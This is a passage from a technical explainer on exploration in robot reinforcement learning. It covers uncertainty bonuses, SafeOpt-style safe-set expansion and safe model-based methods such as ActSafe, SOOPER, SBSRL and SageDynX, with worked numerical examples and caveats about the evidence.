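reward = task reward + λ × epistemic uncertainty.

Here λ is the weight of the bonus, not the noise variance. At λ = 0, the robot is greedy and follows the plan that scores highest under its current model. As λ grows without limit, the method approaches pure exploration.

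A hypothetical toy car receives a reward only when it is parked correctly and a small penalty for moving. Its model's training data contains no examples of the reward. Staying still has a predicted reward of 0 and a total uncertainty of 0.1, while driving has a predicted reward of −2 and a total uncertainty of 5. A car that considers only predicted reward stays still. With λ = 1, the uncertainty is added to the predicted reward, so driving scores 3, staying still scores 0.1, and the car drives. If later data reduces the uncertainty of that drive to 0.2 and the car has found no reward there, the score falls to −1.8 and the car has no reason to repeat the drive.

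Unlike OPAX, SOMBRL simulates rollouts with the model's average prediction, which takes much less computation. It is still optimistic because the error in a policy's predicted reward is at most proportional to the uncertainty along its path, so a large enough λ makes the bonus exceed that error. A policy with a high score must then either perform well or pass through uncertain states, where the robot will collect useful data.

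Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian process models with a smooth enough kernel, the average reward lost per episode by not using the best policy from the start tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that a bonus for information gain also fades to zero as data accumulates, leaving only the task reward.

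In practice, engineers still have to choose the weight λ. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) adjusts it automatically, raising it when the current policy would gain less information than a slowly updated copy of itself. This enforces a minimum level of exploration as a constraint, instead of giving the bonus a fixed weight. In a simulated pendulum task, MaxInfoRL covered the range of angles and speeds much faster than the same learning algorithm without the bonus. It also did better in simulated tasks that penalize large actions, where ordinary random exploration often leads an agent to do almost nothing.

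SOMBRL tests the uncertainty bonus on a real remote-controlled car, a fast one that had to drift into a parking position. The reward gave little guidance until the car was close to success. With the bonus, the car learned the maneuver in 20 episodes. Without it, the same learning method succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay at its starting point. In simulation, the two versions did about equally well when the reward gave steady guidance, so the bonus seems to help mainly when rewards are hard to find.

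### Checking that the data became wider

A robot that earns a high intrinsic reward hasn't necessarily collected better data. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) judge exploration by how well a policy's data can substitute for the experience of following other policies. They construct a simple environment in which the policies that maximize several common rewards, including versions of prediction error and information gain, are not the best explorers. Another policy yields at least as much information about every alternative and more about some. One constructed example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check the data directly.

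The most direct check is state coverage. An engineer divides the possible states into cells and calculates the share that the robot has visited. In Joseph and colleagues' maze, CIG covered the reachable cells fastest, while three methods without ensembles never got far beyond the starting area. The engineer must choose which features of the state to include. If the measure had included wall colors in the maze with changeable walls, a robot caught in the noise trap would have had a misleadingly high coverage score.

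Coverage also doesn't measure the work needed to reach it. In another task, a simulated arm pressed nine buttons, each of which toggled itself and its neighbors, giving 2⁹ = 512 possible configurations. A method that rewarded variety in the observed states reached about the same coverage as CIG but flipped roughly ten times as many buttons. The extra movement would cause more wear on a real arm.

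Another check is the model's error on motions it did not train on. Every method should be tested on the same motions, since a robot that stays still can make its own future easy to predict. OPAX's pendulum test used randomly sampled states and actions, but it measured the model's uncertainty instead of its error. Yu and colleagues measured error by comparing the model's simulated rollouts with the states that simulated robots reached. Across two legged robots, a wheeled vehicle and a robotic hand, prediction error was 35% lower on average with QOED than with exploration that sought total information. The two methods had similar errors in their parameter estimates, so QOED's gain came from learning the parameters that mattered most for prediction.

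For a robot that will have many jobs, the most useful test of exploration may be success on tasks the robot did not see while exploring. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer on data from a simulated cheetah learning to run forward, then used its model for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. On these three tasks, Dreamer did no better than a model trained on random exploration. Plan2Explore, which explored without any task reward, did well on all three and on running forward, where Dreamer also did well. A task reward helps a robot spend less time on states the task doesn't need, but the resulting model may be of little use when the task changes.

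## How can a safe region grow without the robot leaving it?

An intrinsic reward draws a robot toward whatever its model cannot yet predict, including settings that would drive its arm into a cupboard. Safe-set expansion restricts exploration to a safe set, which contains the settings, states or policies that the robot can certify as safe from what it already knows. The robot starts with at least one safe setting, tries others close to it, and uses the results to certify settings a little farther away. The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015).

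### Optimism and pessimism

Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting, x, that controls how fast an arm swings cups into a dishwasher rack. Each trial yields a safety measure, such as the arm's smallest distance from a cupboard minus a required margin. This measure must never fall below a threshold h. SafeOpt models it with a Gaussian process, whose confidence band at x runs from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x). The engineer also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the measure can change per unit of x.

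Pessimism means judging safety by the worst case that the data still allow. If x is already in the safe set, SafeOpt adds another setting x′ when

l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h.

x′ must be safe even if the true value at x is as low as the band allows and the measure falls as fast as possible between x and x′.

SafeOpt is optimistic, meaning it plans as if the unknown will turn out well, only when choosing among settings that have passed the pessimistic test. It considers two kinds of setting. A potential maximizer might be the best setting in the safe set, because its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound there. An expander might enlarge the safe set, because a result as good as u(x) would certify at least one new setting. SafeOpt tries whichever of these has the widest confidence band, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. In the original algorithm, reward and safety are the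 same quantity, so SafeOpt looks for the highest reward without accepting any reward below h.

### A worked example

Suppose a setting x is safe when its safety measure is at least 0, and the measure changes by at most 2 per unit of x. At x = 1.0, the lower bound on the measure is 0.6. The measure therefore cannot fall below 0 before 1.0 + 0.6/2 = 1.3, so the arm may try any setting from 1.0 to 1.3. A trial at 1.3 gives a lower bound of 0.4, which extends the safe set to 1.3 + 0.4/2 = 1.5.

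Now suppose the lower bound keeps falling along the same straight line, reaching 0 at 1.9, and the measurements are so precise that the true value is almost equal to the bound.

| Trial | Setting tried | Lower bound | Safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.18 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.12 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 1.82 |

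In each trial, the arm moves a third of the remaining distance to the boundary, so its steps shrink and it never crosses the boundary. It comes within 0.1 of the boundary after six trials and within 0.01 after twelve.

Noise stops the expansion earlier. If the arm could only determine the measure to within 0.1, its lower bound would reach 0 at a setting of 1.75, where the true value would still be 0.1. Settings between 1.75 and 1.9 would be safe, but the arm could not certify them.

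### Why the search goes to the edge

Suppose that before the trial at 1.3, the upper bound there is 1.0. A result of 1.0 would extend the safe set to 1.8, so setting 1.3 is an expander. Setting 0.5, well inside the safe set, might have an upper bound of 1.2. Even a result of 1.2 would certify settings only up to 1.1, which the arm can already use. A trial at 0.5 could still teach the arm something, but it would not extend the safe set.

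A robot that chooses settings by reward alone can fail to explore the edge of its safe set, which keeps the set from growing. Suppose reward is measured separately from safety, and it peaks at setting 1.0, dips at 1.4 and reaches a higher peak at 1.7. An arm that always tries the most promising setting in its safe set may settle near 1.0 because the settings at the edge look poor, and so never certify 1.7 as safe.

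Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a search of this kind, which picked the setting with the highest upper bound on reward from a similar safe set. They used 100 random functions, 100 starting points for each, and 100 trials per run. On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable reward. The other search sometimes got stuck because it failed to expand the safe set from boundary settings whose rewards were only just above the threshold.

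The comparison drew its functions from the Gaussian process that both algorithms assumed, which favored them. Sui and colleagues also used recorded data on movie ratings and on spinal stimulation in injured rats. In the rat data, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and rarely made an unsafe choice, but neither dataset involved a robot.

### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both every trial is safe and, after enough trials, SafeOpt finds a setting whose reward is within ε of the best it could reach safely. The engineer chooses δ. The probability applies to the whole search, so it already accounts for small risks adding up from trial to trial. Halving ε quadruples the number of trials the theorem requires, ignoring some slowly growing terms.

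The theorem's benchmark is the best setting that SafeOpt can reach through a chain of certified steps, which may be much worse than the best safe setting overall. The theorem also depends on everything the engineer supplied at the start. Brunke and colleagues write in their survey that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem.

### Tuning a quadrotor

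*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. A small drone had to move 1 m sideways and settle within a five-second trial. The algorithm tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone responded to its position error and to its speed. Some of the 10,000 combinations it could choose from would certainly have crashed the drone. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with one of those, because the Gaussian process was most uncertain there.

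The drone began with gains that were stable but performed poorly. SafeOpt first tried three similar combinations of gains, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best area. None of the combinations it tried in 30 flights fell below the safety threshold, and it found gains that made the drone respond quickly and smoothly.

Even if they were independent, thirty clean flights would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The threshold also applied to performance, on the grounds that an unstable controller usually performs badly, so it tested safety only indirectly. A controller that reacts very strongly can follow its target well on average but overshoot and demand more than the motors are allowed to deliver. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore models each safety limit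 separately from performance and tries a setting only if the pessimistic bound satisfies every limit.

### Expanding over places instead of settings

A drone can begin each trial from the same position, but a rover has to travel to the places it measures and must not get trapped there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, therefore also requires that the robot be able to return safely from any state added to the safe set.

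The rover first uses the lower bounds and the smoothness limit to find states that should be safe. It then sets aside any it cannot yet both reach and leave safely, but may add them later, perhaps after measuring a gentler slope nearby. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated rover exploring digital terrain models.

### Safe regions beyond unsafe ones

In the one-dimensional example, the measure reaches 0 at setting 1.9. Suppose it stays negative until 2.6 and then becomes positive again, with the best setting at 3.0. SafeOpt can never reach that setting, because it would have to certify a chain of settings leading there, and those between 1.9 and 2.6 are unsafe. This may also be a problem for real controllers, since two very different combinations of gains can both keep a robot stable while the combinations between them do not.

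Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get around this by interrupting trials. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe, but a robot's movement takes time, and a bad controller usually needs a moment to do damage. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It starts the robot from other states and learns which settings are safe from each of them.
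3. It tries settings outside the safe set while monitoring the robot. If the robot nears the edge of the states covered in the second stage, GoSafe switches to a setting that is safe from there.

If a trial finishes without a switch, its setting was safe. GoSafe adds that setting to the safe set and expands from it as before.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which falls unless a controller keeps correcting it. They tuned two gains, with 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. In the third stage, most trials ended early with a switch to a backup setting. GoSafe found a second safe region that contained a slightly better controller than SafeOpt had found, and the pole never fell in any of several runs. A method that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10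 and 7 failures respectively. Avoiding those failures took GoSafe more than 100 additional trials on this pendulum.

GoSafe's second stage is impractical for most robots because it explores a grid over the state space. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) notes that this is already difficult with more than three state dimensions. Its method gets backups from trials that the robot runs anyway. If a controller moves the arm safely from A through B to C, starting that controller at B is also safe, provided that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. GoSafeOpt therefore stores every state the arm passes through in a safe trial and the controller setting used in that trial.

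During a trial of an uncertified setting, the arm may continue only if at least one stored state xₛ, with its setting aₛ, satisfies

l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ × (distance from xₛ + Ξ).

Here the safety threshold is 0, Lₓ limits how quickly safety changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the arm can move between two measurements. Suppose l(aₛ) is 0.5, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.05. The arm may then continue while it is within 0.20 of the stored state. If it is exactly 0.20 away at one measurement, it can be at most 0.25 away at the next, when GoSafeOpt switches to the backup. The worst-case safety value there is 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, which still meets the threshold.

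This works for limits on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance from a wall, but not for limits on a total that accumulates, such as wear. The first half of a trial and the backup could each stay within the wear limit but exceed it together.

Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt 20 times on a simulated arm reaching for a target, with 200 trials per run. It found a separate safe region and came close to the best setting, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The few failures happened during ordinary expansion, not during the trials that relied on backups.

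They then tuned three stiffness values for a real Franka arm following a path beside a wall. GoSafeOpt and a version of SafeOpt each completed three runs of 50 trials without a violation. In one trial, GoSafeOpt tried a setting that sent the arm toward the wall, and the backup steered it away. Its best controller was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's and followed the path more accurately. It also beat SafeOpt's best controller, although nobody could show that the real arm had separate safe regions. With only three runs per method, the difference in performance is less certain than in simulation.

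### When the same command has different results

All these methods assume that a setting is either safe or unsafe, apart from noise in the measurements. But a drone that repeats the same commands in gusty wind may hit a wall on only some flights. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli therefore expand a set of controls that are safe with high probability in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025). They aim to learn the dynamics, not to find the best controller, so their method directly addresses how to gather wider data.

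The robot starts with one control known to be safe and runs it many times. From these runs, the method estimates how likely the robot is to be in each state, to be safe, and to finish somewhere from which it can start again. It then allows only controls for which the lower bounds on the probabilities of being safe and of being able to start again are high enough. Among these, it chooses the control and the moment for which the estimates are most uncertain, and it stops when the greatest remaining uncertainty is small.

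The guarantee limits the chance of being unsafe at each moment separately, which is weaker than limiting the chance of being unsafe at any point in the run. The theory also requires many runs. In one case the paper works out, the number of runs per control grows with the cube of the number of controls. Ignoring constants, 10 controls would need 1,000 runs each, and 100 would need a million each.

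Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a point moving in a square with a patch of strong random disturbance. Stricter safety limits kept the point out of much of the space. With at most a 10% risk allowed, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 across 1,000 random controls, compared with 0.002 when there was no limit. This is a very large error for a probability, and it shows how little the robot learned about controls it was not allowed to try. However, the guarantee covers only the controls that the method certifies.

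### If the starting point is not safe

All of these methods need a safe starting point. If the engineer mistakenly chooses an unsafe one, the first trial may cause damage, and every setting certified from that starting point is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

Engineers can often find a safe first controller by using a simulator or by choosing one that barely moves the robot. But its performance also needs some margin above the safety threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the threshold equal to the first controller's performance, because the algorithm would then have been unable to certify any nearby controller as safe. When the robot's initial state varies, the first controller has to be safe from every state in which a trial might begin, which is harder to arrange in a kitchen than on a test bench.

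### If safety changes faster than expected

In the worked example, the measure falls by two thirds of a unit for each unit of x, and L is 2. An engineer who assumed an L of 0.5 would calculate that a lower bound of 0.6 at setting 1.0 certifies every setting up to 2.2. The arm could then try 2.1, which would be certified as safe but is past the true boundary at 1.9. An L of 4 would be safe but would halve the first step, and the arm would need 13 trials instead of six to come within 0.1 of the boundary.

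Safe data alone cannot establish L, because the measure might fall gently everywhere the arm has been and then drop steeply just beyond. If the measure jumps, no finite L is correct. Sukhija and colleagues argue that such jumps are undesirable in practice and therefore rare. That is plausible for a drone in open air but less so for an arm that handles fragile objects, since a glass stem can hold under one grip force and snap under a slightly higher one. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work.

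Sui and colleagues point out that SafeOpt can certify a setting without L whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound there is above the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this version on the drone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also criticizes L as an extra critical parameter and chooses trials directly from the Gaussian process. Removing L means the engineer has one less number to guess, but the information about smoothness must then come from the kernel.

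### If the kernel is wrong

In one example, a Gaussian process has a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The safety threshold is 0. After one trial with a result of 1, a band of two standard deviations certifies settings up to 0.46 away as safe. With a kernel width of 3, the same trial certifies settings up to 1.38 away. If the correct width is 1, a setting 1.38 away has about a one-in-three chance of being unsafe.

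The width of the band matters as much as the width of the kernel. Under Sui and colleagues' theorem, the band at trial t must extend

√(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ))

standard deviations on each side. B limits how large and irregular the true function can be under the chosen kernel, and γ is the most information that t trials could provide. With δ = 0.05, t = 30 and γ = 1, this is at least 280 standard deviations, and a band that wide would certify almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues use a much narrower formula, but it also requires B, which no finite set of trials can reveal by itself. In their experiments, they simply set β to 3. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2. The clean records on the drone and the pendulum are therefore evidence that these choices worked on those machines, not evidence for the theorem's guarantee.

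Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend erring on the side of caution by using a narrow kernel and high estimates of the noise and of how much performance varies, though this requires more trials. For the drone, they assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could change performance greatly. Brogat-Motte and colleagues likewise suggest overestimating B when its value is unknown. Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find reasonable ranges for the kernel and the band, then adjusted the other parameters in cautious trials on the real arm. They acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice and call for research to close the gap between theory and use.

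If the measurement error has a known maximum, there is another way to reduce the dependence on the kernel. Subtracting that maximum from a measurement gives a lower bound without a Gaussian process. The engineer can then use L to certify the neighboring settings, but still has to know L.

The original SafeOpt also never removes a setting from its safe set. This makes sense if the robot stays the same, but if a joint loosens or a battery weakens, the robot may keep using a setting that is no longer safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version recalculates the safe set after every trial, so new measurements can remove a setting, but only if the robot happens to test that setting or a similar one.

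### If there are many settings

The drone's 10,000 combinations came from a grid with 100 values for each of two gains. A third setting would raise the total to a million, and seven would raise it to 100 trillion. Some later versions of SafeOpt refine the grid only where necessary, and the information-theoretic method uses no grid.

These changes reduce computation, but the robot still has to gather evidence throughout the region it wants to certify. If each trial certifies one tenth of each setting's range, covering the full range takes at least 10 trials for one setting, 100 for two and 10 million for seven. GoSafeOpt has the same problem. It handles six or seven state dimensions, but its experiments tuned only two to four settings. A neural network policy can have millions of weights, so these methods are much better suited to adjusting a few settings of an existing controller than to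 training such a policy from scratch.

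## How can a robot plan boldly and still keep to a safety limit?

SafeOpt certifies controller settings one at a time. A robot with a dynamics model can instead simulate a whole policy before running it, and each real rollout improves the model's predictions for other policies. Four recent methods use such a model to explore where its predictions are uncertain, as OPAX does, while keeping safety estimates pessimistic, as SafeOpt does.

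The pessimistic judgment covers every plausible model, meaning every version of the dynamics that fits within the confidence band around the predictions. Suppose a push should leave a cup 5 cm from the edge of the counter, give or take 4 cm. The cup stays on the counter under every plausible model, so the arm may push it. If the band were 6 cm on each side, the cup would fall under at least one plausible model, and the arm would first have to learn more from gentler pushes.

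### Exploring first, then doing the task

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the robot ignores its task. Among the policies that pass a safety test, it runs the one whose rollout should meet the most model uncertainty. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the policy with the highest task reward, still subject to the test:

the largest value of E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] under any plausible model ≤ d.

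Suppose the limit d is 10 and the model's average prediction of a policy's expected cost is 6. If one plausible model predicts a cost of 13, the policy fails the safety check. Exploring with other policies may narrow the range of plausible costs until the worst case is 9, and the policy then passes.

ActSafe's guarantee assumes that a Gaussian process with a known kernel can model the dynamics and that the robot starts with at least one safe policy. With high probability, every policy ActSafe runs then keeps its expected cost within the limit. After enough exploration, its final policy is also within ε of the best one it could reach through a chain of certified policies. The number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 64, leaving aside other terms that also grow.

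In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalty. OPAX, which has no safety constraint, incurred penalties, and so did a version of ActSafe that relied on the average prediction. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For robots that learn from camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. In tests, simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, with the total penalty for unsafe behavior limited to 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe broke this limit far less than the three algorithms it was compared with, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. However, the first 200,000 of the 5 million training steps were a warm-up during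 which unsafe behavior carried no penalty. An untrained network cannot judge safety, so a physical robot would need another source for this early data.

A simulator is one possible source of training data. In another test, the robot trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation before moving to a second with different motors or floor damping. Pessimism was important for staying within the safety limit after the move, but it sometimes lowered the reward.

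A safety constraint can also speed up exploration, as it did for the simulated Mars rover. On a harder version of the pole-and-cart task, ActSafe learned to swing the pole up after a million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. The constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller region that contained the reward, while OPAX also explored unsafe states.

### Spending a cost budget step by step

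ActSafe decides whether a policy is safe before the episode begins. SOOPER (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) makes a new decision at every step. It needs a cautious backup policy that should stay within the safety limit even under the worst plausible model. An engineer can train one in a simulator or on recorded data.

At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action. SOOPER then calculates

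total = cost so far + pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost.

The forecast assumes that the robot takes the proposed action once and follows the backup policy from then on. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy chooses the action instead. With a budget of 10 and 6 already spent, a forecast of 3 gives a total of 9, so the robot can continue. A forecast of 5 gives 11, which triggers the backup. (The actual method also discounts future costs.)

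The forecast always assumes that the backup policy will take over next, so nobody has to certify the exploring policy. It can be a large neural network that would cause damage if it ran unsupervised.

Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too hard, so SOOPER simulates the backup policy with the average prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty:

forecast = E[sum of (cost + λ × model uncertainty)].

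The forecast of 5 might consist of a predicted cost of 2 and a penalty of 3 for uncertainty. If more data reduces the penalty to 1, the forecast falls to 3, and the robot can take the action that previously triggered the backup.

The exploring policy trains on rollouts simulated by the dynamics model. Each rollout ends where the backup would take over, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup would earn from there. Suppose one route earns 10 before triggering the backup, which would earn another 20, for a total of 30. The policy learns to prefer a route that stays within the budget and earns 45. If that second route earned only 25, handing over to the backup would be better.

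This turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on two simulated tasks because the policy received no signal that it was triggering the backup. With the early endings, the robot relied on the backup less and less as training went on.

SOOPER also adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward, so it can explore and learn the task at the same time. This makes a stronger guarantee possible. ActSafe's theorem allows arbitrarily poor task performance during the exploration phase, while SOOPER's limits the reward lost over all of training. Ignoring a term for the amount of information available, the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. This loss is relative to the best policy that satisfies the true constraint,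 not just the best one reachable through a chain of certified policies.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with backup policies trained under different physics. It stayed within the safety limit on all five and matched or beat every competing method that also stayed within it. In another test, they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. These disturbances violate the theorem's noise assumption, but SOOPER still satisfied the constraints.

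The backup policy can also provide a starting point for learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task and gave SOOPER a backup trained on the larger goal. A competing method started its exploring policy from the same network but used a handwritten backup that only braked. This method stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two versions that trained the exploring policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

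### Testing a plan in several models

SOOPER still requires an engineer to choose the weight λ for its uncertainty penalty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SBSRL, a method that draws several complete dynamics models at random and simulates each policy in all of them. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit in every sampled model.

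Suppose three sampled models predict safety costs of 4, 5 and 12 for a policy, and the limit is 10. SBSRL rejects the policy because the third model might be right, even though the mean prediction of 7 is under the limit. As data comes in, SBSRL clips each sampled model to fit inside the latest confidence band. If clipping lowers the third prediction from 12 to 8, all three predictions are under the limit and the policy becomes acceptable.

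None of the sampled models will be exactly right, so the theory also requires a safety margin. With a margin of 1, every sampled model has to predict a cost of at most 9.

SBSRL replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement to gather a minimum amount of information. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are safe and expected to encounter at least a set total of model uncertainty. The table shows how this might work for a car with two safe routes and a minimum uncertainty total of 2.

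| Stage of learning | Fast route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Reward 50, information 3 | Reward 40, information 5 | Fast route |
| Later | Reward 50, information 1 | Reward 40, information 2.5 | Detour |
| End | Reward 50, information 0.5 | Reward 40, information 1 | Fast route |

At the end, neither route meets the information minimum, so SBSRL drops that requirement and maximizes reward alone. A bonus of 10 per unit of information would have sent the car on the detour in the early stage, even though the fast route was informative enough. With a bonus of 1, the car would never have taken the detour.

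MaxInfoRL and SBSRL both enforce a minimum level of exploration, but SBSRL also uses its minimum to decide when to stop. If no safe policy can meet the minimum, the model must already be fairly accurate wherever the robot can safely go. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that SBSRL's final policy is then within ε of the best policy it can reach through a continuous path of safe policies. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of episodes.

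SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode when tested with Gaussian processes on the pendulum and the pole on a cart, using 30 sampled models and five random seeds. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe explored for three episodes or five before pursuing the task.

The minimum still needs some tuning. SBSRL stops exploring early if the minimum is too high for any policy to meet, and learning can take longer if it is too low. In theory, a bad choice affects only how well the robot learns its task, because the safety test is separate.

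### Two experiments with a race car

SOOPER and SBSRL both learned on a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind tires without hitting them, despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The penalty for a collision equaled the car's kinetic energy, so it was much smaller for a gentle touch than for a fast crash.

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's backup policy in a physics simulator, then ran the learning process on the real car five times, each with a different random seed. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as with the backup policy, and measurements showed that it satisfied the safety constraint throughout. They then trained a new backup on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and repeated the experiment with five more seeds. SOOPER again improved on the backup while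 satisfying the constraint.

These experiments show that a neural network policy can improve while running on a fast physical robot without exceeding a safety limit. But they compare SOOPER only with its own backup policy, so they do not show how much of the safety came from the switching rule.

In the SBSRL experiment, Vignola and colleagues trained the initial model on 25,000 steps recorded with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The cost budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tires. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the budget. A version that checked only the average cost predicted by the ensemble's five networks had higher costs during training. This suggests that testing the policy against every network made the car safer, as it did in simulation.

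Both experiments are small. Even if every training run stayed within its budget, five runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, and three runs with a rate of up to 63%. The car also performed only one kind of task, in a laboratory with a motion-tracking system.

### Learning without starting over

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL learn in episodes, so a person or a machine has to return the robot to a starting position between episodes. SageDynX, the algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need these resets because it learns during one continuous run.

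Its constraint is also stricter. Each plan must keep the robot within its limits at every step, under every plausible model and for any disturbance up to a known maximum. The plan must also end in a region known to be safe, such as an open space where a drone can hover. Once the drone has gathered useful data, it makes a new plan from its current position rather than flying back first, and that plan must also include a safe way back. If it can't find anything informative to do from there, it returns to the safe region and starts a new plan.

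A drone with an uncertain model might not reach the state it needs data on. SageDynX therefore looks for a safe plan that would reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. Suppose that model predicts that a turn will bring the drone to an unfamiliar speed. If the drone reaches that speed, it collects the data it needs. If it ends up far from the predicted path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the drone has collected data where the error occurred.

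SageDynX also checks whether it has learned enough for the task. It calculates the highest reward that any plausible model allows and a lower bound on the reward of a plan known to be safe. If these are 100 and 70, exploration might still improve the reward by up to 30. If more data brings them to 92 and 90, little improvement is possible, so SageDynX can stop exploring even if it has learned almost nothing about maneuvers that the task doesn't need.

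With high probability, SageDynX keeps the robot within its limits at all times and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The robot must start in a safe region where it already knows the dynamics well. Larger disturbances make the guarantee less precise. Planning far ahead can be difficult because small errors grow. If an error can grow by 20% at each step, an uncertainty of 1 mm per step could put the robot off course by 19 cm after 20 steps and by more than 7 m after 40.

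Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX only in simulation, on a drone following a heart-shaped path and on a race car, with ten seeds for each. They measured each method's total shortfall compared with a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX fell short by about a tenth as much as a controller that never updated its model, and about a tenth as much as a two-stage method that explored for the first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before pursuing the task. This is further evidence that exploring only where the task requires it saves time.

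### How the four methods compare

| Method | Safety limit | Resets | Required at the start | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Expected total cost under the worst plausible model | Yes | At least one safe policy | Policy training under a pessimistic constraint |
| SOOPER | Expected discounted cost | Yes | A safe backup policy | Ordinary policy training, plus a check at every step |
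| SBSRL | Expected total cost in every sampled model | Yes | A model good enough to certify one policy | Simulating each policy in every sampled model |
| SageDynX | Limits on states and commands at every step | No | A safe region with well-known dynamics and a bound on disturbances | A new plan whenever useful data arrives |

SageDynX offers the strongest protection. The other three methods apply the limit to an average, so a single rollout can exceed it. For example, suppose a car running SOOPER has accumulated a cost of 6 against a limit of 10, and the forecast for the rest of the rollout is 3. The car may continue, but if an unlucky skid then adds 8, the rollout ends at 14. This can happen because the theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, but not that the actual cost of each rollout does.

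This protection requires a harder calculation while the robot is moving. SageDynX took about 32 milliseconds to compute a sequence of commands for the simulated car, while a controller that issues 60 commands a second has less than 17 milliseconds for each. SOOPER and SBSRL do most of their computation between episodes. SOOPER's additional parts did not slow training significantly compared with other methods that learn a dynamics model. Each of SBSRL's simulated experiments took under an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

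Vignola and colleagues also compared SBSRL directly with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed safe throughout and earned more reward than SOOPER. Both methods started from policies trained offline with SBSRL, so the results do not show how they would compare if the backup came from a good simulator. All four papers come from overlapping groups at ETH Zurich, so tests by other groups would provide stronger evidence about which method works best.

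### Where the proofs stop applying

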